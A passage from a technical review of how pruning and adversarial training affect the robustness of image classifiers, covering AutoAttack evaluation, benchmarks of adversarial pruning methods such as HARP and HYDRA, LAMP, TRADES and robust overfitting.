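1. **Remove the same share of filter norm from each layer, rather than the same number of filters.** Suppose one layer has filters with norms 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and another has 3, 3, 2 and 2. Removing half the filters in each takes away 10% of the total norm in the first layer and 40% in the second. A limit of 20% also removes four filters altogether, but three come from the first layer and one from the second.
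2. **Keep the dominant filters similar in size.** A penalty during training reduces the variance among the norms of the largest 5% of filters in each layer. This lowers the spread s in the bound but leaves the small filters easy to remove.

With these changes, clean and robust accuracy both fell less under pruning. In another experiment, penalizing alignment between consecutive layers also helped. Barsbey and colleagues caution that such measures may not remove the problem completely.

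### Choosing the kind and degree of sparsity

Removing whole neurons from a fixed layer cannot raise its largest singular value. A layer with singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) can become (1, 0, 0, 0), which has the same largest amplification and half the Frobenius norm. It becomes (2, 0, 0, 0) only if later training restores the norm. The certificate of Pedley and colleagues applies when weights are removed and nothing else changes, while the bound of Barsbey and colleagues applies when the same total norm is concentrated in fewer places. The two results are compatible, and the second is more relevant to a user who fine-tunes after pruning.

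Whether sparsity applies to individual weights or whole neurons explains much of the remaining disagreement. Most of the gains came from removing individual weights, while most of the evidence of harm comes from concentrating weight in a few neurons, filters or singular values. Ye and colleagues also found that removing individual weights preserved robustness better than removing filters. When Barsbey and colleagues combined the two kinds of sparsity, a penalty that pushed individual weights towards zero offset some of the harm from dominant neurons, as their bound predicts, but not the harm from dominant singular values.

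One result does not fit this explanation. When Merkle and colleagues used the L2 attack, networks that had lost whole filters were more robust than those that had lost individual weights, and some were more robust than the dense network even at high sparsity. But with 1/16 of the filters left, clean accuracy fell from about 86% for the dense network to between 67% and 80%, depending on the method. Barsbey and colleagues found that compressible networks were also less robust under L2 attacks, but they varied how concentrated the weight was instead of simply removing filters. A lower overall norm after pruning might explain the difference, but neither paper tests this.

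Without adversarial training, removing 50% to 75% of a network's individual weights is unlikely to do much harm and may help slightly against weak attacks, but it doesn't defend against perturbations of 8/255. With adversarial training, higher sparsity is reasonable, since methods such as HYDRA and HARP kept most of the robust accuracy at 90% sparsity. Robust accuracy is a better basis than clean accuracy for choosing the sparsity level.

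If the hardware only benefits from removing whole filters, it is safer to remove a moderate number and save the rest of the memory another way, such as by storing each weight with fewer bits. Barsbey and colleagues recommend such combinations. If many filters have to go, pruning a network trained to be compressible is still better than pruning an ordinary one, and limiting the spread among the large filters should reduce the loss of robustness.

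## Testing a sparse network and comparing methods

Robust accuracy is only a good basis for choosing a sparsity level or a pruning method if the attack is strong and the comparison is fair. Merkle and colleagues found that much of the earlier work on pruned networks used unsuitable attacks or never said clearly what the attacker knows and may do. A sound test has six steps:

1. Fix the perturbation budget before seeing any results, and assume that the attacker knows the weights of the pruned network. Perturbations computed for the dense network are too weak a test.
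2. Run AutoAttack on the whole test set.
3. Measure robust accuracy at smaller and larger budgets too, and plot it against the budget.
4. Test the dense network in the same way.
5. Prune the same dense network by magnitude to the same sparsity, fine-tune it for equally long and test it too.
6. Repeat the pruning and fine-tuning with several random seeds, and report the average and the spread.

The size of the test set matters because many methods differ by only a point or two. For a robust accuracy near 45%, the choice of images alone gives a standard error of about 0.5 points with 10,000 test images and about 1.6 points with 1,000.

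### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies PGD's loss and fixed step size as two common reasons why it misses harmful perturbations.

PGD normally raises the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. The gradient of this loss shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 3 points. The network gives the wrong class a probability of about 5%, and the gradient is large enough to follow. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every answer the same, but the lead becomes 300 and the probability of the wrong class falls to about 10⁻¹³⁰. In 32-bit arithmetic, this rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and the network looks robust. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network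 with this problem. Almost all its gradients were zero until they divided its scores by a constant.

They therefore proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

**DLR = −(correct class's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)**

For scores of 5, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −3/4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. The loss becomes positive when the network gives a wrong answer.

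To solve the other problem, they developed AutoPGD, which starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best perturbation found so far. Across 43 networks, the most effective fixed-step version of PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.8% with the cross-entropy loss. AutoPGD reduced it to 54.0% with the same loss and to 48.5% with DLR, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step size.

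AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss
- AutoPGD with a version of DLR that aims for nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, also with nine target classes
- Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. It has no settings to tune, so users can't weaken the test by choosing them badly. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 networks it was more than ten percentage points lower.

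They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as final proof of robustness. In *AttackBench*, a comparison of attacks, Cinà and colleagues (2025) advise also testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones. If Square Attack succeeds on many images where the gradient attacks failed, the gradients are probably misleading and the network needs closer study.

A weak attack can also change which network looks best. Zhao and Wressnegger tested the same ResNet18 networks with ten-step PGD and with AutoAttack. MART, listed in the table, is a form of adversarial training that emphasises images the network gets wrong.

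| Network | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dense, TRADES | 53.2 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10, dense, MART | 53.7 | 46.4 |
| SVHN, dense, TRADES | 57.1 | 42.1 |
| SVHN, 99% sparse, HARP with TRADES | 57.8 | 36.4 |
| SVHN, 99% sparse, HYDRA with TRADES | 49.1 | 40.7 |

On SVHN, HARP is almost nine points ahead of HYDRA under PGD but four points behind under AutoAttack. HARP's network also appears slightly more robust than the dense one under PGD, but is almost six points less robust under AutoAttack. Subtracting a fixed amount from the PGD figures can't correct for this, because PGD overstates robustness by anywhere from about 4 to 21 points in this table.

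### Conflicting studies

Differences in testing explain some of the disagreement about whether pruning itself makes a network more robust. In *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) reviewed studies of pruning without adversarial training and found evidence of both harm and benefit. The studies that found a benefit, by Guo and colleagues and by Jordao and Pedrini, included more experiments, but neither used the PGD attack. Wang and colleagues did use it in an unpublished 2018 study, and neither their dense nor their pruned networks withstood it.

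Pavlitska and colleagues also point to retraining after pruning, which both favourable studies included and without which robustness drops badly. Results also depend on what the pruned network is compared with. Comparing it with the large network it came from shows how much performance was lost, while a small dense network of the same size is the baseline for judging whether pruning was worthwhile.

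### The benchmark of adversarial pruning methods

Piras and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) reviewed how researchers had tested 26 methods. The original papers reported AutoAttack results for only nine, although some of the other methods are older than AutoAttack. Three were tested using PGD with fewer than ten steps. The HYDRA paper reported robustness at several budgets, but no paper plotted a full curve of robustness against budget.

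Piras and colleagues then retested the methods with available code. They count 11 usable implementations, though their result tables list 10 methods. They pruned 168 networks, using ResNet18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and ran AutoAttack on the full test sets with a perturbation size of 8/255. The table shows clean and robust accuracy for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, pruned by removing individual weights. PwoA trains the pruned network to imitate a robust dense one. In this comparison, it started from HARP's dense network.

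| Method | Dense network | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.38 / 45.40 | 83.38 / 45.69 | 83.11 / 45.50 |
| Flying Bird | – | 80.69 / 46.49 | 77.42 / 46.10 | 75.40 / 42.02 |
| PwoA | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.29 / 45.35 | 82.58 / 41.25 | 76.33 / 28.95 |
| ADMM pruning | 79.06 / 44.42 | 80.54 / 43.68 | 79.33 / 42.56 | 71.17 / 37.21 |
| HYDRA | 79.28 / 46.92 | 76.74 / 43.34 | 76.16 / 42.45 | 72.21 / 38.80 |
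| Robust Bird | – | 78.16 / 43.35 | 79.27 / 44.60 | 69.36 / 37.08 |
| TwinRep | – | 76.37 / 42.93 | 73.19 / 41.47 | 64.97 / 36.10 |

Flying Bird is the most robust at 90% and 95% sparsity, and HARP at 99%. They are the only two methods above 40% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity, and the same is true with VGG16. Piras and colleagues suspect that both do well because they adjust how many weights each layer keeps. HARP's own experiments support this, but the evidence is weaker for Flying Bird because Flying Bird also moves connections throughout training.

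The ranking is different on SVHN. With ResNet18 at 99% sparsity, TwinRep reached 43.4% robust accuracy and HARP 34.4%. With VGG16, Flying Bird led at every sparsity level. Piras and colleagues had to adapt several methods to SVHN, and some networks failed to train, so they base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they compared only HARP and HYDRA, using ResNet50. HARP's robust accuracy was two to three percentage points higher at each sparsity level, with 23.4% against 21.4% at 90% sparsity.

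The benchmark compares complete training recipes, of which choosing weights is only one part. At 90% sparsity, ADMM pruning produces a less robust network than HARP, but its dense starting network was also five points less robust. ADMM pruning lost 0.7 points relative to its dense network, while HARP lost 4.1. With VGG16 at the same sparsity, HYDRA gained a point relative to its dense network, while HARP lost 2.3. For someone who already has a robust dense network, these changes matter more than the final ranking.

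Piras and colleagues also compared their AutoAttack results with the PGD results in the original papers. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity:

| Method | Original paper, PGD | Benchmark, AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying Bird | 50.97 | 46.49 | 4.48 |
| TwinRep | 49.30 | 42.93 | 6.37 |
| Robust Bird | 49.09 | 43.35 | 5.74 |

The weaker attack probably explains only part of the difference, because the benchmark networks came from new training runs. When Zhao and Wressnegger switched from PGD to AutoAttack on the same ResNet18, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 3.7 to 4.8 points with ordinary adversarial training or TRADES. TwinRep's accuracy fell by 6.4 points, so a point or two of that may come from a less successful training run.

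### A cheap baseline: magnitude pruning with LAMP

Papers on adversarial pruning rarely compare their method with magnitude pruning, according to Piras and colleagues. They tested this baseline in its plain form and with layer-adaptive magnitude-based pruning (LAMP), which *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning* (2020) introduced. LAMP chooses how many weights each layer keeps without any extra training. It gives every weight a score, which *Layer-adaptive Structured Pruning Guided by Latency* (2023) writes as

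**score = weight² / sum of the squares of all weights in the layer that are at least as large**

The sum includes the weight itself. LAMP then removes the weights with the lowest scores across the whole network. Suppose a network has two layers with three weights each and may keep three in total:

| Layer | Weights | LAMP scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 0.31, 0.07 |
| B | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 1, 0.39, 0.18 |

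Ranking the weights by size across the whole network would keep all of layer A and none of layer B, so no information could pass through. LAMP keeps the 3 from layer A and the 0.5 and 0.4 from layer B. The largest weight in each layer scores 1, the highest possible score, which keeps LAMP from removing an entire layer.

LAMP also protects small layers. If all the weights in a layer were the same size, their scores would be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A cut-off of 0.01 would then keep 100 weights in any layer, which is about 6% of the first layer of VGG16 but only 0.005% of a layer with two million weights. Real weights vary in size, so the difference is less extreme, but small layers still keep a larger share of their weights, as they do in the allocation that HARP learns.

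The next table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Network and baseline | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, plain | 39.69 | 37.57 | 30.04 |
| ResNet18, LAMP | 42.19 | 39.94 | 36.98 |
| VGG16, plain | 35.54 | 32.47 | 27.52 |
| VGG16, LAMP | 40.12 | 37.81 | 33.07 |

With ResNet18 at 99% sparsity, adding LAMP to magnitude pruning raised robust accuracy by almost seven points, to about the level of ADMM pruning and Robust Bird but still 8.5 points below HARP. At 90% sparsity, magnitude pruning with LAMP came within 1.5 points of ADMM pruning, HYDRA, Robust Bird and TwinRep. A new method therefore has to beat magnitude pruning with LAMP, not just plain magnitude pruning, to justify a more complicated search.

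Merkle and colleagues used random pruning as a further check. They trained a ResNet18 without attacks and retrained it after each round of pruning. At 93.75% sparsity, clean accuracy was 86.2% with a random mask and 86.0% with magnitude pruning. At about 98.4% sparsity, it was 48.8% with a random mask and 82.4% with magnitude pruning. If a random mask does as well as the method under test, the sparsity is too low to tell whether the method chooses weights well.

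### Robust accuracy at other budgets

One network may be more robust than another at 8/255 but less robust at 2/255 or 16/255. AutoAttack needs a separate run for each budget, but a minimum-norm attack covers every budget in one run because it searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify each image. Suppose the sizes of these perturbations for ten images are 0, 0, 3, 5, 6, 9, 11, 12, 15 and 20, in units of 1/255, where 0 means that the network misclassifies the unperturbed image. Robust accuracy is then 80% at a budget near zero, 70% at 4/255, 50% at 8/255 and 10% at 16/255. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives the robustness curve.

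Piras and colleagues drew such curves with the Fast Minimum-Norm attack. They tuned its settings for each network on 2,048 images, then attacked the remaining test images. On CIFAR-10, HARP was the most robust at small budgets. Flying Bird typically led only in a narrow range around the usual budget of 8/255, and HYDRA led at large budgets.

The curves can cross because they start at different clean accuracies and fall at different rates. At 90% sparsity, HARP drops 38 points between no attack and AutoAttack at 8/255, while Flying Bird drops 34 and HYDRA 33. HARP classifies more images correctly than HYDRA without an attack, but more of them seem to lie close to the decision boundary, where a small perturbation can change the prediction. If the attacker can only make very small changes, HARP is the best choice of the three. The perturbation budget should reflect what an attacker could do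 in practice, since anyone who picks it after seeing the results can make any of these methods look best.

### Removing filters instead of single weights

Structured pruning usually loses more robustness than unstructured pruning at the same sparsity because it allows fewer masks. In a VGG16 layer with 512 input channels, each filter has 4,608 weights, and a structured mask must keep or remove them all together. Unstructured pruning allows the same masks and many others, so its best mask can't have a higher adversarial loss on the training data than the best structured mask.

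The table shows robust accuracy at 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10.

| Method | ResNet18, weights | ResNet18, filters | VGG16, weights | VGG16, filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM pruning | 43.68 | 37.30 | 39.92 | 31.79 |
| HARP | 45.40 | 41.59 | 42.83 | 35.62 |
| PwoA | 45.35 | 28.56 | 30.49 | 18.39 |
| TwinRep | 42.93 | 44.30 | 41.84 | 42.14 |

TwinRep is the exception, with slightly higher robust accuracy when it removes filters. This is consistent with the argument about masks, because a method may not find the best mask, and lower training loss doesn't guarantee higher test accuracy. TwinRep is therefore the strongest of the four for removing whole filters, at least on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, HARP and TwinRep were close at 90% sparsity with ResNet18, and TwinRep was ahead with VGG16.

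### When two tests of the same method disagree

HARP's results depend heavily on who trained the networks. Piras and colleagues reran HARP as a baseline for S2AP, their method for finding masks that withstand small changes in the scores. The table compares their HARP results with those from the benchmark and HARP's original paper, all for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| HARP results | Dense network | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
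|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, TRADES | 81.30 / 49.48 | – | 77.90 / 45.53 |
| Original paper, PGD training | 82.89 / 45.30 | – | 80.13 / 45.58 |
| Benchmark | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.38 / 45.40 | 83.11 / 45.50 |
| S2AP's rerun | 81.55 / 49.36 | 81.62 / 49.47 | 80.72 / 42.24 |

At 99% sparsity, the rerun is 3.3 points less robust than the benchmark network. The dense networks are almost equally robust, so the starting point does not explain the gap. Random variation between runs is also unlikely to explain it, because the rerun's standard deviation is only 0.13 points. The benchmark network has higher clean accuracy too, so the rerun did not trade robustness for clean accuracy. Zhao and Wressnegger co-authored S2AP, so a misunderstanding of their method is also unlikely.

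Differences in fine-tuning are a more plausible cause. S2AP's rerun used TRADES for dense training, the mask search and fine-tuning. The benchmark networks' clean and robust accuracy barely changes with sparsity and is close to that of the original paper's PGD-trained dense network. The benchmark may therefore have started from a TRADES network and fine-tuned it with ordinary PGD training. That would explain why it lost four points of robust accuracy at 90% sparsity while the rerun lost none. It would not fully explain the rerun's lower result at 99%, where the learning rate or the choice of checkpoint may also matter. Neither paper gives a reason.

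A user can test whether fine-tuning caused a drop in robust accuracy by fine-tuning the dense network in the same way without pruning it. If its robust accuracy falls as much as the pruned network's, the loss comes from the fine-tuning and not from the missing weights.

Repeated runs are still necessary, even though they can't reveal differences between training recipes. In the S2AP experiments, HYDRA's robust accuracy on ResNet18 had a standard deviation of up to 1.4 points. With three runs each, the difference between two methods that vary this much has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so a one-point gain is weak evidence that one method is better. The benchmark gives only one figure for each network, so Flying Bird's lead of 1.1 points over HARP at 90% sparsity is uncertain. Some results on SVHN also seem to be due to chance variation in training. Flying Bird's robust accuracy on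 that dataset with ResNet18 was 39.8% at 90% sparsity, 47.4% at 95% and 41.8% at 99%.

Two methods did much worse in the benchmark than in their original papers. MAD, which removes the weights that seem to matter least to the adversarial loss, fell short by about five points on CIFAR-10, and the random networks of Fu and colleagues by about 15. At 90% sparsity, a random ResNet18 reached only 14.3% robust accuracy in the benchmark, but 34.4% in the S2AP experiments. With VGG16, the benchmark figure was the higher one, at 27.0% compared with 13.2% in the S2AP experiments. The low figures probably come more from problems with the setup than from a limit of the method. Piras and colleagues could not get the available code for Bayesian connectivity sampling to work with their networks.

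Piras and colleagues invite the inventors of these methods to send in the networks behind their published results. Inventors of new methods can also join the benchmark's public leaderboard by describing their method, running the supplied tests on their trained networks and submitting the results, which Piras and colleagues then check. The leaderboard may therefore include newer or better versions than the tables here, so it is worth consulting before choosing a method.

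## What adversarial training costs in generalisation

Adversarial training can reduce a network's clean accuracy far more than pruning does. In experiments by Sehwag and colleagues, an ordinarily trained VGG16 classified 95.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Adversarial training lowered this to 82.7%, and pruning to 90% sparsity with HYDRA lowered it by only another 2.2 points. The robustness gained also generalises badly, often holding on the training images but failing on new ones.

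### How clean accuracy falls with the budget

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained the same ResNet on CIFAR-10 against attacks of different strengths. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with robust accuracy measured at the attack strength used in training.

| Training budget | Clean | Robust | Robust, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
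| None | 92.2 | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6 | 69.9 | 1.0 |
| 4/255 | 86.5 | 57.8 | 0.1 |
| 8/255 | 79.6 | 41.9 | 0.0 |

Leaving half of each batch unaltered does not avoid the loss. At 8/255, doing so raised clean accuracy by 5.1 points but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. On handwritten digits, adversarial training with a budget of a tenth of the brightness range did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 99.4% compared with 99.3% for ordinary training. The size of the loss therefore depends on the task as well as the attacker.

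### A task with an unavoidable conflict

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the conflict between accuracy and robustness may come from the data, and they constructed a task where it provably does. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability p, for example 95%. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label.

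Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature from an average of 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so the same budget can't reverse its sign.

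A classifier that uses only the weak features is almost perfect without an attack and almost always wrong under one. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% in both cases. The theorem limits every classifier in between. If the budget is at least 2η,

**robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × (1 − clean accuracy)**

At p = 0.95, robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

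The proof compares attacked inputs with unaltered ones. The strong feature is wrong for 5% of the unaltered inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of these, so its answer must match the weak features rather than the strong one at least four times out of five. The attacker creates the same disagreement between features in the other 95% of inputs by reversing their weak features. The classifier's answer again matches the weak features at least four times out of five, but this time they are wrong. It can therefore be right on at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19% of all inputs.

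This argument covers any classifier, however large, and any amount of training data. But the theorem sets this limit only if the perturbation budget is big enough to make the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other, and the strong feature is sometimes wrong.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training also prunes a linear classifier in this task, giving zero weight to every weak feature and leaving one nonzero weight out of 10,001. They saw a similar effect in linear classifiers trained to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training put weight on pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training ignored them. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised its clean accuracy but reduced its robustness. Real images can therefore contain such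 weak features, though a linear classifier on two digits is much simpler than a deep network on photographs.

### Smaller margins

In *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and Jia (2020) adversarially trained a ResNet-56 with budgets of 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps. They measured each image's margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, which is negative when the network's answer is wrong. The larger the budget, the more the test margins clustered around zero.

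They trace this to the layers' singular values, which became more equal in most layers as the budget grew. This smoothing leaves the attacker no direction with an especially large effect, whereas concentration made compressible networks easier to fool. But smoothing also shrinks the differences between images of different classes as they pass through the layers, so some images end up just on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

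The effect on the loss can be misleading. Suppose two networks each sort the same ten test images into two classes. One is confident, with a margin of 6 on nine images and −6 on the tenth. The other is cautious, with a margin of 1 on eight images and −0.5 on the remaining two.

| Network | Test error | Average cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 10% | 0.60 |
| Cautious | 20% | 0.45 |

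The cautious network makes twice as many mistakes but has the lower loss, because cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. Wen and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where larger budgets tended to lower the clean test loss while the test error rose. Training loss also rose, so the gap between training and test loss shrank. In this sense adversarial training acts as regularisation, a restriction that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. This restriction can go too far, since even a network that gives the same answer for every image has no generalisation gap.

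A smaller gap in clean loss doesn't contradict the large robust generalisation gap described earlier, because the two gaps measure different quantities. Even on clean CIFAR-10 images, the gap in error rates grew while the gap in loss shrank.

Small margins can't be the whole explanation for the lost accuracy. Halving all of a network's scores halves every margin without changing any answers, so accuracy falls only if margins shrink more for some images than for others. Wen and colleagues suspect that the inner layers fail to separate adversarial noise from real differences between classes, but they didn't test this. Their theorem is of limited help because its guarantee worsens as margins shrink, whereas the measured loss gap shrank along with the margins. They accept that the bound may be loose and rely on the experiments.

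### Is the conflict in the task or in the training?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that photographs don't resemble the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where no method can avoid the loss of clean accuracy. They measured the distance between training images of different classes as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures for the last two datasets exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images.

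| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

If all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each image to the nearest class gives a classifier that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to a budget of r. An attack within that budget can move an image at most r away from its own class, which leaves it at least r away from every other class. For CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between images of different classes is 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual budget.

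The theorem requires the classes themselves to be separated, but the measurements cover only samples from them. A sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs from different classes almost always differ by a large amount in at least one feature. Among 50,000 samples, the closest pair from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, yet a perturbation budget of 0.06 is enough to create the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Separated samples therefore show that a network can fit the available images robustly, but not that it can learn a rule that is both accurate and robust on new ones.

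The training results of Yang and colleagues also support this. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 99.8% clean and 93.5% robust accuracy on the training images, so there was little conflict between the two goals there. On the test images, it reached only 83.5% and 43.5%. The clean generalisation gap was 16.3 points, compared with 6.2 for ordinary training. Yang and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in current methods, which generalise poorly. But a large network can memorise its training images, so high accuracy on them doesn't show whether a better method would achieve the same on the test set.

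Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute the tradeoff to limited data. They showed that even correct extra training examples can make a model worse. Suppose the true output equals the first of two inputs, so the right weights are (1, 0). The learner always picks the smallest weights that fit its training data. If the data contain no information about either weight, it chooses (0, 0). Adding one correct example with inputs (1, 1) and output 1 changes its choice to (0.5, 0.5). The first weight is now closer to the truth, but the second is further away. If the second input has a variance of 10 and the first a variance of 1, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. A second example, such as (1, 0) with output 1, would determine both weights and remove the error.

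Adversarial training similarly adds correctly labelled examples close to the existing ones. The network has to fit them all and may fit the rest of the data badly as a result. With enough data, this harm should disappear. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. They add that people recognise the altered images easily, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist. Tsipras and colleagues had already countered that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use brittle features that people ignore.

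Tsipras and colleagues also varied the size of the training set. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly for handwritten digits, but the gain turned into a loss as they added data. The difference may first grow and then shrink, so it is risky to extend either curve to unlimited data. The theorem proves that the conflict is unavoidable for some tasks, but nobody has shown that classifying photographs with a budget of 8/255 is one of them. The evidence that better training and more data reduce the loss of accuracy is more direct, and users can act on it.

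### TRADES and its setting

A user has to choose a balance between accuracy and robustness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES for this purpose in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the robust error into the natural error, which is the share of images the network gets wrong without an attack, and the boundary error, which is the share it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to succeed. If a network misclassifies 15 of 100 images and an attack changes the answer for another 35, the robust error is 15% + 35% = 50%.

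TRADES has one term for each part. For two classes, with labels y of +1 or −1 and a score f(x) whose sign gives the answer, it solves

**min over f of the average of [ φ(f(x) · y) + max over |δ| ≤ ε of φ(f(x) · f(x + δ) / λ) ]**

The function φ is a loss that is small for positive numbers and large for negative ones, such as φ(a) = log₂(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The first term is low if the network gives the right answer for the clean image. The second is low if the network gives the same answer for the clean and altered images, whether or not that answer is right.

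Suppose the label is +1, the clean score is 2 and the attack lowers it to −0.5. The first term is 0.18. The second is 1.9 with λ = 1 and 8.7 with λ = 1/6, so a smaller λ puts more weight on preventing the attack from changing the prediction. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the extremes with a line divided into short segments whose labels alternate, each as long as the attacker's budget. A very large λ leads to the classifier that follows every segment, which has no natural error but 100% robust error, while a very small λ leads to one that always predicts "positive" and is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

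Multi-class versions usually replace 1/λ with a parameter β, so a higher β puts more weight on robustness. Yang and colleagues tried three values of β. The table shows clean accuracy, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD and, for CIFAR-10, the robust generalisation gap in percentage points.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Gap | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 / 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.5 / 7.9 |
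| PGD | 83.5 / 43.5 | 49.9 | 90.3 / 82.3 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0 / 43.7 | 44.6 | 92.3 / 79.9 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6 / 46.6 | 47.7 | 90.8 / 82.3 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5 / 48.6 | 42.7 | 88.9 / 82.1 |

Raising β does not always trade clean accuracy for robustness. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 1 to 3 improved both. On Restricted ImageNet, raising it from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by almost two points without improving robustness. Even users who care only about robustness therefore have reason to try several values on validation images.

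### Robust overfitting and when to stop

Rice and colleagues found a drop in robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on every other dataset they tried. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD, converted from their error rates.

| Dataset and budget | Best checkpoint | End of training | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
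| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 |

The drop was smaller against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, at 2.7 points, but even larger on ImageNet, at 31.8 points. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly did not prevent the drop and led to a less robust best checkpoint. Wider networks were more robust at their best and at the end of training, but they also overfitted. Using a smaller network therefore does not solve the problem by itself, although sparse training with Flying Bird made the drop much smaller.

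Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training and kept the best checkpoint. For a ResNet18, the checkpoint chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test result. A small validation set is enough, so there is no reason to choose a checkpoint by its test results.

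Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods. The published TRADES network, taken from an early checkpoint, had 56.6% robust accuracy, while plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES training to the end, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. However, this comparison used PGD as the attack. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests with AutoAttack, which is stronger, a dense ResNet18 trained with TRADES was about four points more robust than one trained with PGD, so TRADES may still have an advantage that didn't show up under the PGD attack.

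Rice and colleagues then tried other common remedies for overfitting, each with its best setting. These included cutout, which hides a random square of each training image, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

| Remedy | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on absolute weights (L1) | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| Penalty on squared weights (L2) | 53.6 | 44.8 |
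| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Extra images | 59.8 | 52.9 |

Only training on extra images clearly improved on early stopping. The L1 penalty, which makes a network sparser by pushing weights to zero, had the lowest-scoring best checkpoint.

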